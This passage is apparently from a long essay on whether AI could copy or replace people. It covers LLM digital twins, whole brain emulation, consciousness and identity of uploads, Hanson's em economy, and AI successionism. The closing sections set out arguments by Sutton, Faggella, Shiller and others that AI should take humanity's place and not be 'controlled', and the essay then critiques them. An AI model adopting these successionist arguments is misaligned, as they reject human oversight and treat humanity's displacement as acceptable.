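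The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, but this measure is generous, because an answer that misses by one point on a seven-point scale still scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629. A model given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, education and party, scored 0.746, so hundreds of further answers added almost nothing to accuracy.

The extra answers did help the twins tell people apart. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which measures whether people who score high have twins who score high, averaged 0.20, against about 0.15 with demographics alone. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model with only demographics might guess 3 for both, while the twins might guess 3 and 5. Both methods miss by one point each time, but only the twins get the order right. A correlation of 0.20 is still weak, about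 the same as that between height and intelligence. Even a perfect copy would score below 1, since people don't always answer the same question the same way, but this can't plausibly explain most of the shortfall.

Peng and colleagues found several regular errors:

- The twins differed from each other less than people do on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
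- They knew too much. On questions with a correct answer they tended to show perfect knowledge, which is a serious fault in a copy of someone who would have got the answer wrong.
- They showed people's well-known tendency to stick with a preselected option in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one. The model had probably read about the classic experiment.
- They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
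- They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts, and found targeted advertising less intrusive.

Newer models and richer data have reduced some of these errors. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, agents given a person's interview and survey data agreed with that person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. The gaps in accuracy between education and income levels also shrank. But these agents still exaggerated the effects of experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

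The two studies disagree partly because their questions differed. The General Social Survey mostly covers settled opinions and circumstances, which come up naturally in a long interview, whereas Peng and colleagues put people in situations that the twins had no record of. Better models alone don't seem to solve the problem. The versions Peng and colleagues tried included twins built on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was only 0.23. Present twins are fairly good at reporting what someone thinks and much worse at predicting what that person will do in a new situation, which is consistent with the results of the economic games.

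*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds a similar weakness in predictions of personality from people's writing. Many models had a low average error because their predictions stayed close to what is typical of the population, though GPT-4 was the most convincing exception. Such predictions work well for typical people, but unusual people are the best test of whether a model has captured an individual.

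Simulating a population is a different and easier task. The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) uses no interviews or individual training records, yet scores 84 per cent at predicting the direction of differences between groups. That may be all a pollster needs, but an accurate forecast of a country's opinions is not evidence that the software has copied any individual who lives there.

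### Chatbots of the dead

Several companies sell chatbots modelled on people who have died. An early one was a private project by the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda, who trained a chatbot on thousands of text messages by her friend Roman Mazurenko after he died in a road accident in 2015. Some of his friends found it strikingly like him, and others refused to talk to it. In 2025 a court in Arizona watched a video in which an AI likeness of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead, addressed his killer and spoke of forgiveness. The software supplied a face and a voice, but Pelkey's sister had written the words, based on what she thought he would have said.

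It is hard to measure how good such copies are, because the dead cannot take a survey or repeat it two weeks later, so people who knew them have to judge. Relatives are well placed to notice a wrong word, but they may also want the likeness to succeed and fill the gaps from their own memories. A person's messages are also a biased sample of them, since few people write to their mother as they write to their boss. Like the model trained on a diary, the chatbot has to invent whatever the messages leave out.

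Even for living people, researchers have hardly tested this kind of likeness. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a proposal for how to study AI copies of personalities, calls the results of Park and colleagues the strongest evidence available but notes that they cover only questionnaires and set tasks. They don't show whether judges, a spouse or a close friend could tell an agent from the person in live conversation, or whether the likeness would last as the person changed.

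### From a brain to a program

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to skip the diary and copy the brain that wrote it. It means building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its working. The process has four steps:

1. Scan. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
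2. Trace. Software follows every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. People correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, or wiring diagram.
3. Model. Researchers give every neuron and synapse equations that describe how it responds to signals and how it changes with experience.
4. Run. A computer works out the brain's activity from moment to moment, with a simulated body and surroundings to supply sensations and carry out movements.

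Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, wrote the plan that the field still uses. They argue that researchers could simulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they knew all its parts and the rules by which the parts affect each other, just as a careful copyist can reproduce a book in a language he can't read. But the copyist has to know which marks matter, and nobody knows which details of the brain matter. If the timing of each neuron's signals is enough, the job is far smaller than if the model has to track proteins.

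The table gives some of their estimates for a human brain at different levels of detail. The years show when they thought a $1 million computer could run each model. The earlier date is based on supercomputer trends and the later one on ordinary computers.

| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Forecast in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | Average activity of each group | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
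| Spiking network | Signals of each neuron, state of each connection | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Electrical state of small sections of each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Proteome | Also the concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| Single molecules | The position and movement of every molecule | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

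At a workshop Sandberg and Bostrom held in 2007, most of the experts thought emulating a brain would require a level of detail somewhere between a spiking neural network and the metabolome. Even within that range, the computing power required varies by a factor of ten million.

The largest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ calculations per second in 2022, so speed is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a spiking network. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, and that memory and the links between chips now limit such models more than processing speed does. Nobody has a wiring diagram of a human brain, so these networks don't copy any particular person's.

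### The fly and the human

The best brain maps are of the fruit fly. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of a whole adult female brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took 33 person-years. Another group has since released the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system.

The neuroscientist Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 field report, and his colleagues turned the female fly's wiring into a working model. They used very simple neurons and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. They set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons would make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies, mainly on feeding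 and grooming. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions.

That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, and it suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal. But the model had no body, its neurons were silent until stimulated, and it left out most of the effects of chemicals such as dopamine, which change how whole circuits behave. Feeding and grooming are also among the best-understood fly behaviors. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. Scanning had destroyed the original fly's brain, so the researchers had to test the model against other flies and couldn't check whether it shared the original's habits. The model is therefore evidence about how fruit flies feed, but it doesn't show that anyone has copied a particular fly.

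A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Sandberg and Bostrom assume it has 10¹⁵ connections, 20 million times as many as the fly's. At the rate of the FlyWire project, correcting the tracing for 86 billion neurons would take about 20 million person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest human sample scanned at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain, and that people had fully corrected only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Uncompressed images of a whole human brain would fill at least two billion one-terabyte disks.

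The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, largely because AI does more of the tracing. At that price, reconstructing every neuron in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish. The cost would have to fall about another thousandfold before a government could fund a human connectome as an ordinary large science project.

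### What the wiring leaves out

Scanning the brain may prove the easier half of simulating a person. The essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes reading out the state of a particular brain from knowing the rules by which neurons compute. Without those rules, there would be no way to run even a perfect scan.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard the rules are to find. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. After forty years of work, models can reproduce particular behaviours, such as crawling, but no one has completely emulated the worm. Electron microscope images show where neurons connect but very little of the chemistry that determines how strongly one affects another. To fill the gap, researchers need recordings from the living brain, and no method has yet captured every signal from more than 90 per cent of an animal's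 neurons at once. In humans, such recordings cover tiny regions, usually in patients already having treatment.

The most useful test in the near future may be whether the wiring of an individual larval zebrafish's brain predicts that brain's activity. Researchers recorded over 70,000 neurons in one fish for about two hours, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected a map of the same fish's wiring within about a year. If researchers learn to make this prediction reliably in small animals, they might be able to apply it to a human brain whose activity nobody could fully record. If they can't, a map of a human brain's wiring would be extremely expensive and still not enough to simulate that brain.

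### What "completely" would require

A literally complete copy of a person would reproduce every molecule. This would require 10⁴³ calculations per second, equivalent to ten trillion trillion of the first supercomputers to pass 10¹⁸. Copying detail smaller than molecules would be even harder, because quantum physics limits what anyone can measure in the original.

Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that such detail is necessary. A program that lets a modern laptop play games written for an old console imitates the console's logic, not the electrons in its chips. Emulation would be feasible if the brain also has a level below which the details stop mattering. A laser has such a level, so engineers can predict its behaviour without following each atom. Turbulent water has none, because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain is like turbulent water, whole brain emulation won't work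 at any practical level of detail.

Even an excellent copy would soon stop doing exactly what the original does, because as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow into large ones. But the original person would also have behaved differently after a slightly different morning, and people repeat only 80 per cent of their own survey answers, so it is unreasonable to expect a copy to match them more closely than that. It is fairer to require that the copy stay within the range of what the person might have done. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing whether people who know someone well can tell the copy's responses from that person's. To count as complete, the copy would have to pass this test in situations that nobody had recorded, and go on learning as the person would have. Even a copy that passed might not be conscious or be the same person.

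No existing system comes close to simulating a person completely. Language models partly meet the behavioural standard, for opinions that people state in surveys. The fly model partly meets the standard of working as the brain does, for a few of the species' circuits. No one has shown that a model reproduces an individual animal. This doesn't prove that a complete simulation of a person is impossible, and Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in 2008 that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if electrical models are detailed enough. But they based that date on computing power, which has turned out to be less of an obstacle than the missing data.

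They also listed artificial intelligence among the technologies that might overtake emulation, and so far it has. AI systems now outperform people at many kinds of intellectual work without copying anyone's brain. If digital people ever exist, superior machines will probably have come first and helped to build them, so a forecast that AI will surpass us doesn't depend on whether anyone can be uploaded.

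## Would a complete simulation be a person, and could it take a person's place?

Suppose engineers overcame all these obstacles and built a perfect simulation of a particular woman. Call her Ruth. According to the popular claim, Ruth would then live on in the computer, and nobody would need the old Ruth any more. This merges four questions:

1. Does the simulation behave as Ruth would?
2. Does it have experiences, or does it feel nothing?
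3. Is it Ruth, or someone else who is exactly like her?
4. Does its existence make Ruth dispensable?

A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the next. George Eliot imagined machines that do everything people do and feel nothing. A perfect twin of Ruth would have experiences but still not be Ruth. Even if scanning moved Ruth herself into the computer, as a train might move her to another city, she could reasonably object to being moved. A perfect simulation behaves like Ruth by definition, so the disagreement is about whether it would have experiences, whether it would be Ruth, and whether it could take her place.

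### Would it feel anything?

Philosophers use "consciousness" or "subjective experience" for what it is like to taste coffee or have a headache. Functionalism is the view that experience depends on what a system's parts do and how they affect each other, whatever they are made of. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, points out that software could be conscious only if a narrower view, computational functionalism, is true. This view holds that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness. Someone could believe that silicon hardware wired like a brain would be conscious and still doubt that a program simulating a brain would be.

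*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends functionalism with an imaginary operation. Surgeons replace one of Ruth's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. They then replace its neighbours in the same way and continue until no neurons remain, so Ruth behaves normally throughout. If the all-silicon Ruth felt nothing, her experience must have disappeared during the operation, either suddenly or gradually.

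If Ruth's experience disappeared suddenly, swapping one neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, and the surgeons could turn it on and off by swapping that neuron back and forth. No known fundamental law of nature has such jumps. If her experience faded instead, with half her neurons swapped she might sit at a basketball game, seeing faint pink where she once saw bright red and hearing the crowd as a distant rumble. Yet she would say, and apparently believe, that the shirts were dazzling and the noise was deafening. She would be conscious and sane, but wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing. Chalmers finds it much more plausible that her experience would never fade.

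The chips might still produce different experiences, such as blue where the neurons produced red. Chalmers answers this by imagining a switch between the two. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so replacing at least one tenth of the brain must make a noticeable difference. The surgeons install chips for that tenth as a backup and switch control back and forth between the neurons and the chips. The apple in front of Ruth looks red to her, then blue, then red again, but she doesn't notice the change even while staring at it, because the parts of her brain interact exactly as before.

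The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced by chips. She wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in her brain for this thought to occur. He argues that the remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and that Searle surely doesn't mean the chips are having the thought.

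This is a strong argument, but it relies on the premise that a rational person can't be badly wrong about her own experience. The philosopher Ned Block objects, in Seth's summary, that the argument begs the question, since experience can change without the person noticing. People do overlook surprisingly large changes in a scene, but they usually see them once somebody points them out, and Ruth could never notice the change in her experience even then. But all the evidence for the premise comes from people with living brains, so it might not hold for Ruth. Performing the operation wouldn't settle the matter, because the chips would make Ruth report that nothing had changed whether or not that was true.

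### Simulated storms and living bodies

Searle argued in 1980 that people who expect a program to have a mind confuse simulating something with producing it. A computer model of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet, and a model of a fire doesn't burn anything down. He applied this to brain simulations too, using the example of a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces correct answers in Chinese, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. Searle thought something other than a brain could have a mind, but only if it had the same causal powers as a brain, which he thought running a program doesn't supply.

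The usual reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing. As a comment on the LessWrong post *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* puts it, a simulated hurricane won't get anyone wet, but a simulated calculator really adds. So the storm example counts against simulated minds only if experience is more like rain than like addition. Chalmers argues in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that it is more like addition, because the mind depends on a pattern of causes and effects that a computer can reproduce. He answers the water pipes example by saying that it seems just as odd that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, yet they do.

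Seth accepts that a simulated computation is a real computation. He also rejects a popular argument from the other side, that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person. That argument assumes that simulated people can feel, which is the point in dispute. The storm example therefore illustrates Searle's conclusion but does little to support it.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth argues that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. Some neurons, for example, apparently fire to clear away waste from their own metabolism. A chip that matched such a neuron perfectly would need a metabolism, so he thinks Chalmers's operation fails with the first neuron.

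Chalmers had anticipated part of this. He says that if no chip can do what a neuron does, then a silicon copy with the same organisation can't exist, and his principle covers only copies that do have it. This saves the principle, but means it applies to fewer real machines. However, a simulation of a whole brain doesn't have to fit into living tissue. It could include simulated waste and its removal, at the finer levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom considered. Seth sees a contradiction in this hope, because a model's need for so much biology suggests that biology probably matters in its own right. That doesn't follow, since the model might need the detail only to get the behaviour right. But the earlier question about the storm still applies, because simulated metabolism may or may not contribute to any feeling.

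Seth's more original argument is that perhaps only living things can be conscious. The brain's most basic function is to keep its body alive, which it does by predicting and regulating things such as heart rate and blood oxygen. He suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside, which would explain why they are mostly good or bad. Every cell also constantly rebuilds itself to stay alive, whereas a computer does not rebuild its chips.

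Critics dispute the last step. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, calls Seth's view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary, considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on which materials could support consciousness. Seth explains rather well why human feelings are so concerned with the body, but this doesn't show that something without a living body would feel nothing. He also points out that everything most people agree is conscious is alive, but until recently the same was true of everything that could hold a conversation. Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view.

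### What AI researchers and the public expect

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults about this for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). The table gives their median probability estimates.

| Statement | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| One will by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
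| One will by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| None ever will | 10% | 25% |

Respondents disagreed much more than the medians show. The researchers' average for 2024 was 12 per cent, so some of them must have given quite high figures. The researchers had all published at leading AI conferences, which makes them experts on building these systems but not on consciousness. Both groups were only somewhat confident in their forecasts. The question was also about AI systems in general, and someone who doubts that a chatbot will ever feel anything might still expect a copy of a human brain to do so.

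The public and the researchers differed on whether behaviour is evidence of experience. Most of the public thought an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. There was no ability in the survey that most researchers thought required it. If the researchers are right, a simulation could pass every test of behaviour without settling whether it has experiences. Both groups gave a median probability of 60 per cent that people would be able to tell if an AI system had experiences.

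### Two copies of one person

Now suppose the simulation is conscious. A clinic destroys Ruth's brain while scanning it, then runs the scan on one computer in Lisbon and another in Oslo. Both copies wake up remembering the same childhood and walk to the clinic, and both say they are Ruth.

They can't both be right, because two things identical to a third are identical to each other, and the copies are two people by any ordinary count. By the evening one might be cheerful and the other homesick, and neither can feel what the other feels. Neither has a better claim to be Ruth, so it seems neither is. But if the clinic had run only the Lisbon copy, many people would have said that Ruth had survived there. Whether the woman in Lisbon is Ruth would then depend on whether a technician in Oslo had pressed a button, which is hard to believe.

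On a bodily theory of identity, a person is a living body, or at least a living brain, so Ruth died in the clinic however many copies of her are running. The theory is simple, and it gives the natural answer if the scan leaves Ruth unharmed, which is that she is the woman still lying in the scanner. Gradual change is harder to account for, because a body replaces most of its matter over the years, and defenders of the theory have to explain why replacing it with silicon would be fatal.

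On a psychological theory, a person continues wherever her memories, character and intentions do, as long as each stage of her life grows out of the one before. This explains why most people think they would go with their brain if surgeons moved it to another body. To handle the Lisbon and Oslo case, defenders of the theory usually add that there must be only one such continuation. But a strict version of that rule implies that after a harmless scan, Ruth stops existing as soon as the copy starts, even though she is still awake and talking.

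The British philosopher Derek Parfit concluded in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is psychological continuity rather than identity. On this view, Ruth has reason to care that somebody in the future will have her memories and character, and will have them because she did. Running one copy would preserve this, and running a second would take nothing away from the first. Parfit therefore thought that a person facing division into two should regard it as about as good as ordinary survival, even though neither of the resulting people would be her.

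In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading can work only if a mind is an abstract object, more like a novel than a particular printed copy of it. Ruth could then have as many instances as a novel has copies. He adds that the leading theories of identity are incompatible with uploading because they treat a mind as one particular thing. One weakness of the comparison is that printed copies of a novel keep the same text, whereas the two Ruths start to differ on their first morning and might vote for different parties after ten years.

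| View | Scan destroys Ruth, one copy runs | Scan destroys Ruth, two copies run | Scan leaves Ruth unharmed, one copy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Ruth is dead | Ruth is dead | Ruth is the woman in the clinic |
| Psychological, with the rule against rivals | Ruth is the copy | Neither copy is Ruth | Strictly, neither is Ruth |
| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives twice | What matters survives in both |
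| Mind as an abstract object | The copy is an instance of Ruth | Both copies are instances | Both women are instances |

In *Uploading* (2014), Chalmers gives plausible arguments for both pessimism and optimism about whether a person survives uploading. If the scan leaves Ruth alive, the copy is plainly somebody else. Destroying Ruth changes nothing about the copy, so it is still somebody else, and destructive uploading kills her. But suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of her brain with chips each month. Hardly anyone would say that she died in any one month, yet after 100 months her brain is entirely silicon. Both conclusions could be true if survival depends on how the upload is done, but then one of two physically identical machines could be Ruth and the other a stranger. On Parfit's view, once we know what happened to the brain and how the resulting mind relates to the old one,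 there is no further fact about which machine is really Ruth.

Parfit's view is convincing as advice to Ruth before the scan, but it is harder to accept afterwards. If the scan leaves her unharmed and a technician then says that she can be killed because her copy is running, Parfit's view implies that her death would be much less bad for her than it sounds. Parfit accepted a conclusion of this kind. But Ruth and her copy are now two people with separate futures. Killing Ruth would leave only one of them, and the copy would not live the rest of Ruth's life for her.

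### Dispensable for what?

Whether someone is dispensable depends on the purpose. Ruth's employer wants her work done, and a copy could do it, but so could an AI system nothing like her. Her daughter wants her mother. She might accept a copy, or she might feel about it as some of Roman Mazurenko's friends felt about his chatbot. Ruth also wants to live. People don't normally think that a person's right to live depends on being hard to replace. If it did, identical twins would have less of a right to live than other people.

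The popular claim presents the step from copied individuals to a copied civilisation as only a matter of more computers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the most detailed account of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson uses ordinary economics to work out how such a society would function. He assumes that emulations, or "ems", arrive before any other AI that can do most human jobs. Employers who could copy a trained worker for the price of the hardware would copy the best one many times, and wages would fall to about what it costs to run an em.

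Most ems in Hanson's world are copies of fewer than a thousand people. They live in virtual surroundings, typically think roughly a thousand times as fast as humans, and spend much of their time working. An em that needs help may copy itself for a few hours' work, after which the copy ends or retires to a slower speed that costs less to run. The economy doubles in size every month or so, and the whole age may last only a year or two of calendar time. Biological humans live outside the em cities on the returns from their investments, if they have any.

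In this scenario, almost nobody would move into computers. The copies would take over humanity's place in the economy, but they would be made from only a thousand of eight billion people, or one in eight million. Ruth would be among those thousand only if she were an exceptionally good worker.

A society of copies would also have little economic reason to raise children, since copying a skilled adult is quicker than educating a child. Human societies regularly gain new people, through the birth of children, who haven't made up their minds yet. A copied population could still argue and learn, but it would start from a thousand adult personalities, all selected for their output.

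Institutions would need rebuilding, because existing ones are designed for people who each have one body and die once. It is unclear whether Ruth's heirs should inherit if her copy is running, or whether Oslo should share the punishment if the Lisbon copy commits a crime. Voting is the hardest case. If every copy has a vote, whoever can afford the most computers can win an election by making more voters. If copies can't vote, most of the minds in the society have no say in how it is run. Respondents to the survey by Dreksler and colleagues leaned towards giving AI systems duties but no vote. Strong majorities wanted a system that they were confident had subjective experience to have responsibilities, such as being accountable for its actions, but civil and political rights were still among the things they supported least. They might be more generous to a copy of someone they knew.

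One person's consent doesn't carry over neatly to many copies either. Ruth can agree to a scan, but her copies have to live with the result. Each would wake up remembering that it had agreed to work for a few hours and then end, and might by then have changed its mind. People who refused to be scanned could be displaced without anyone forcing them into a computer, because the ems could outbid them for land and energy, as AI-run businesses do in the account of gradual disempowerment by Kulveit and colleagues.

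Hanson mostly sets aside whether ems are conscious, since his forecasts depend only on what they do. If Searle or Seth is right, his crowded cities would contain no more feeling than Eliot's machines. His assumption that emulations come first also looks weaker now, because AI is so far ahead of emulation in the race he described. An employer with a cheaper AI system has no reason to hire a thousand copies of Ruth, so emulation would mainly be a way for people who could afford it to try to outlive their bodies.

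## The argument that replacing humanity would be good

Successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, expect much the same future as the pessimists, but they hope for it. Butler's fictional writer could say only that the thought of being surpassed horrified him, and a successionist would answer that his horror doesn't show that being surpassed would be bad.

Elon Musk has used the same metaphor to express both fear and hope about superintelligence. In August 2014, according to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, he wrote that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that it was unfortunately becoming more probable that they were. A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and hands control to the operating system. By April 2025 he was repeating the prediction without expressing regret. On 5 October 2026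 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that Gary Marcus took Musk's description of humanity as a biological bootloader for machine intelligence to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. This may read too much into one sentence. A bootloader stays on the disk after it has run, so the metaphor suggests that people lose control, not that they die. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) notes that Musk still points to the risks of AI. On another occasion, according to Gizmodo, he predicted that a far-sighted AI would want to raise the human birth rate.

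### From mind children to worthy successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave successionism its modern form in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that culture was taking over from genes as the main thing people hand down, and that intelligent machines would eventually carry it on without us. This prospect alarmed him less than it did many people because he regarded the machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". The last two humans in Campbell's 1932 story found similar comfort, but Campbell was writing fiction and Moravec was making a forecast. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, quotes Moravec in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025).

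In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument at a party between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. When Musk worried about what it might do to people, Page accused him of speciesism, or treating some minds as inferior because they run on silicon.

The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more careful case in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that if we can give future generations a much better world by making a fairly small sacrifice, we have a strong moral reason to do so. Artificial beings designed to have good lives might make better use of the planet's resources than our descendants would. Shiller concluded that if we become able to create such beings, we should engineer our own extinction. This need not involve killing anyone, since a generation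 could simply have no children.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems through rewards, urged people in a 2023 talk to prepare for AI succession and not resist it. He too compares AI systems to children. In a remark that Kulveit quotes, he says we don't treat children "as machines that must be controlled".

The market researcher Dan Faggella wants people to build a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take over. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York. Sigal Samuel attended and reported on it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch, and asked whether AI might carry the flame further. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived. He said the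 human spirit would live on because AI systems had learned from human writing.

Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and Samuel concludes that the view is not a fringe one. But attendance is weak evidence of what people believe. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, came to argue that AI should remain a tool.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, these writers' arguments look roughly like this:

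1. What matters is minds and how their lives go, not which species they belong to.
2. Future AI systems could have far more of what matters than people do.
3. Preferring people just because they are people is therefore a prejudice, like racism.
4. So we should let AI systems take our place.
5. They will take it anyway, and resisting them is futile or harmful.

Not every proponent relies on every step. Shiller's argument would work even if replacement were easy to avoid, whereas Sutton's relies heavily on the claim that it is inevitable.

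### Can a better mind make up for a lost one?

The first step, that every kind of mind counts, is plausible. Most people think a dog's pain matters, and they would presumably think the same of an intelligent alien's. But the argument also requires a different claim, that one mind can make up for the loss of another.

Suppose the Earth could support either eight billion people whose lives are worth 5 points each, or twenty billion AI minds whose lives are worth 10. If value simply adds up, replacing the people raises the total from 40 billion points to 200 billion. Yet the people would lose everything, while the AI minds would not have missed anything if nobody had created them. Hardly anyone adds up value this way when thinking about children, and it would be monstrous for parents to exchange their daughter for two happier ones.

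Shiller answers this well by pointing out that if people live out their lives and have no children, nobody loses a life, and the choice is between two populations that don't exist yet. But the people alive now would lose something. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people do would seem pointless if they knew humanity was about to end. Machines could perhaps finish our work in mathematics, but they wouldn't need a cure for cancer.

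Even if we add up value this way, successionists still need a reason to get rid of people. The usual one is that people take up resources. This has some force if the successors stay on Earth, but Faggella and Musk are thinking of the whole cosmos, and the Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The argument from resources therefore gets weaker as the machine future that successionists promise gets larger.

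### Would the successor have more of what matters?

The second step fails if the successors feel nothing, and nobody knows how to tell whether they feel anything, as with a simulated Ruth. By Faggella's own standard, the flame would have gone out if the galaxy were full of unconscious machines. The researcher's remark about the human spirit doesn't solve this problem, because a library also preserves the human spirit, and nobody would accept a library as a replacement for eight billion people.

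A successionist can reply that the gamble is still worth taking. Suppose the human future is worth 1, and a machine future is worth 10 if machines are conscious and 0 if they aren't, with even odds of each. Replacing people now has an expected value of 5, compared with 1 for keeping the human future. But finding out first whether machines are conscious has an expected value of 5.5, because people could keep their own future if the machines turned out to feel nothing. Waiting is better unless the delay would destroy more than about 9 per cent of the value. A delay of a few centuries should destroy far less than that if the successors would last for billions of years.

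We may never find out whether machines have experiences, in which case waiting for an answer would gain nothing. That would be a reason for people and machines to share the future, since we at least know that people have experiences.

It is also unclear what the successor is supposed to have more of. Faggella calls it "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, says that as far as he can tell this means something like the spark of life. Other candidates are easier to define but give absurd results. On one standard mathematical measure of complexity, for example, the most complex string of symbols is random noise. Without a clearer standard, nobody can check whether a given successor is worthy.

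### Is it a prejudice to prefer people?

The charge of speciesism comes from the debate about animals, and it has some force here too. If an AI system could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering because it ran on silicon. But people can refuse to be replaced without believing that an AI's interests matter less than their own. Similarly, a woman who won't give her house to a family that would enjoy it more need not think that the family's happiness counts for less than hers.

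Bernard Williams defended this kind of partiality in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who study humanity and conclude that the universe would be better without it. Williams thought that a human asked to weigh the aliens' reasons could properly respond by asking which side the questioner was on.

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, takes a similar position, which he calls "human chauvinism". In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he argued that people built civilisation and are therefore entitled to go on directing it, even if AI systems join the conversation. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with his conclusion but objects that he never explains what is good about human beings. This omission matters if he wants to inspire people, but it matters less in a reply to successionists, because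 people don't have to prove that they make good use of their place in the world before they refuse to give it up.

People have used loyalty to their own kind to excuse terrible things, so it needs limits. Parents may spend their money on their own children, but they may not steal food from the neighbours' children. In the same way, loyalty to humanity can justify keeping a place for people in the world, but not treating conscious machines as slaves.

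Samuel gives a different reply, that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable to ourselves. But if blissful machines existed, their lives would be valuable to them, so her principle would count in their favour too. Her reply works better before anyone has built such machines, because there are none yet whose lives could be valuable to them.

### From "will happen" to "should happen"

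Sutton gave Dwarkesh Patel four reasons in 2025 why he thinks succession is inevitable: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. The last claim has the same gap as other arguments that infer power from intelligence.

Even if he is right about what will happen, it doesn't follow that it should happen. Everyone alive today will die, but that doesn't make death good or give anyone a reason to bring it forward. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement called effective accelerationism, moves from "will" to "should" unusually openly. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours matter that captures more and more energy, and he wants to help this along, but a physical tendency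 doesn't give anyone a duty to advance it.

The prediction that people can't prevent succession does, if correct, give them a reason to work for the least bad kind. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule over everyone. He told Teslo that this was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and he feared extinction more.

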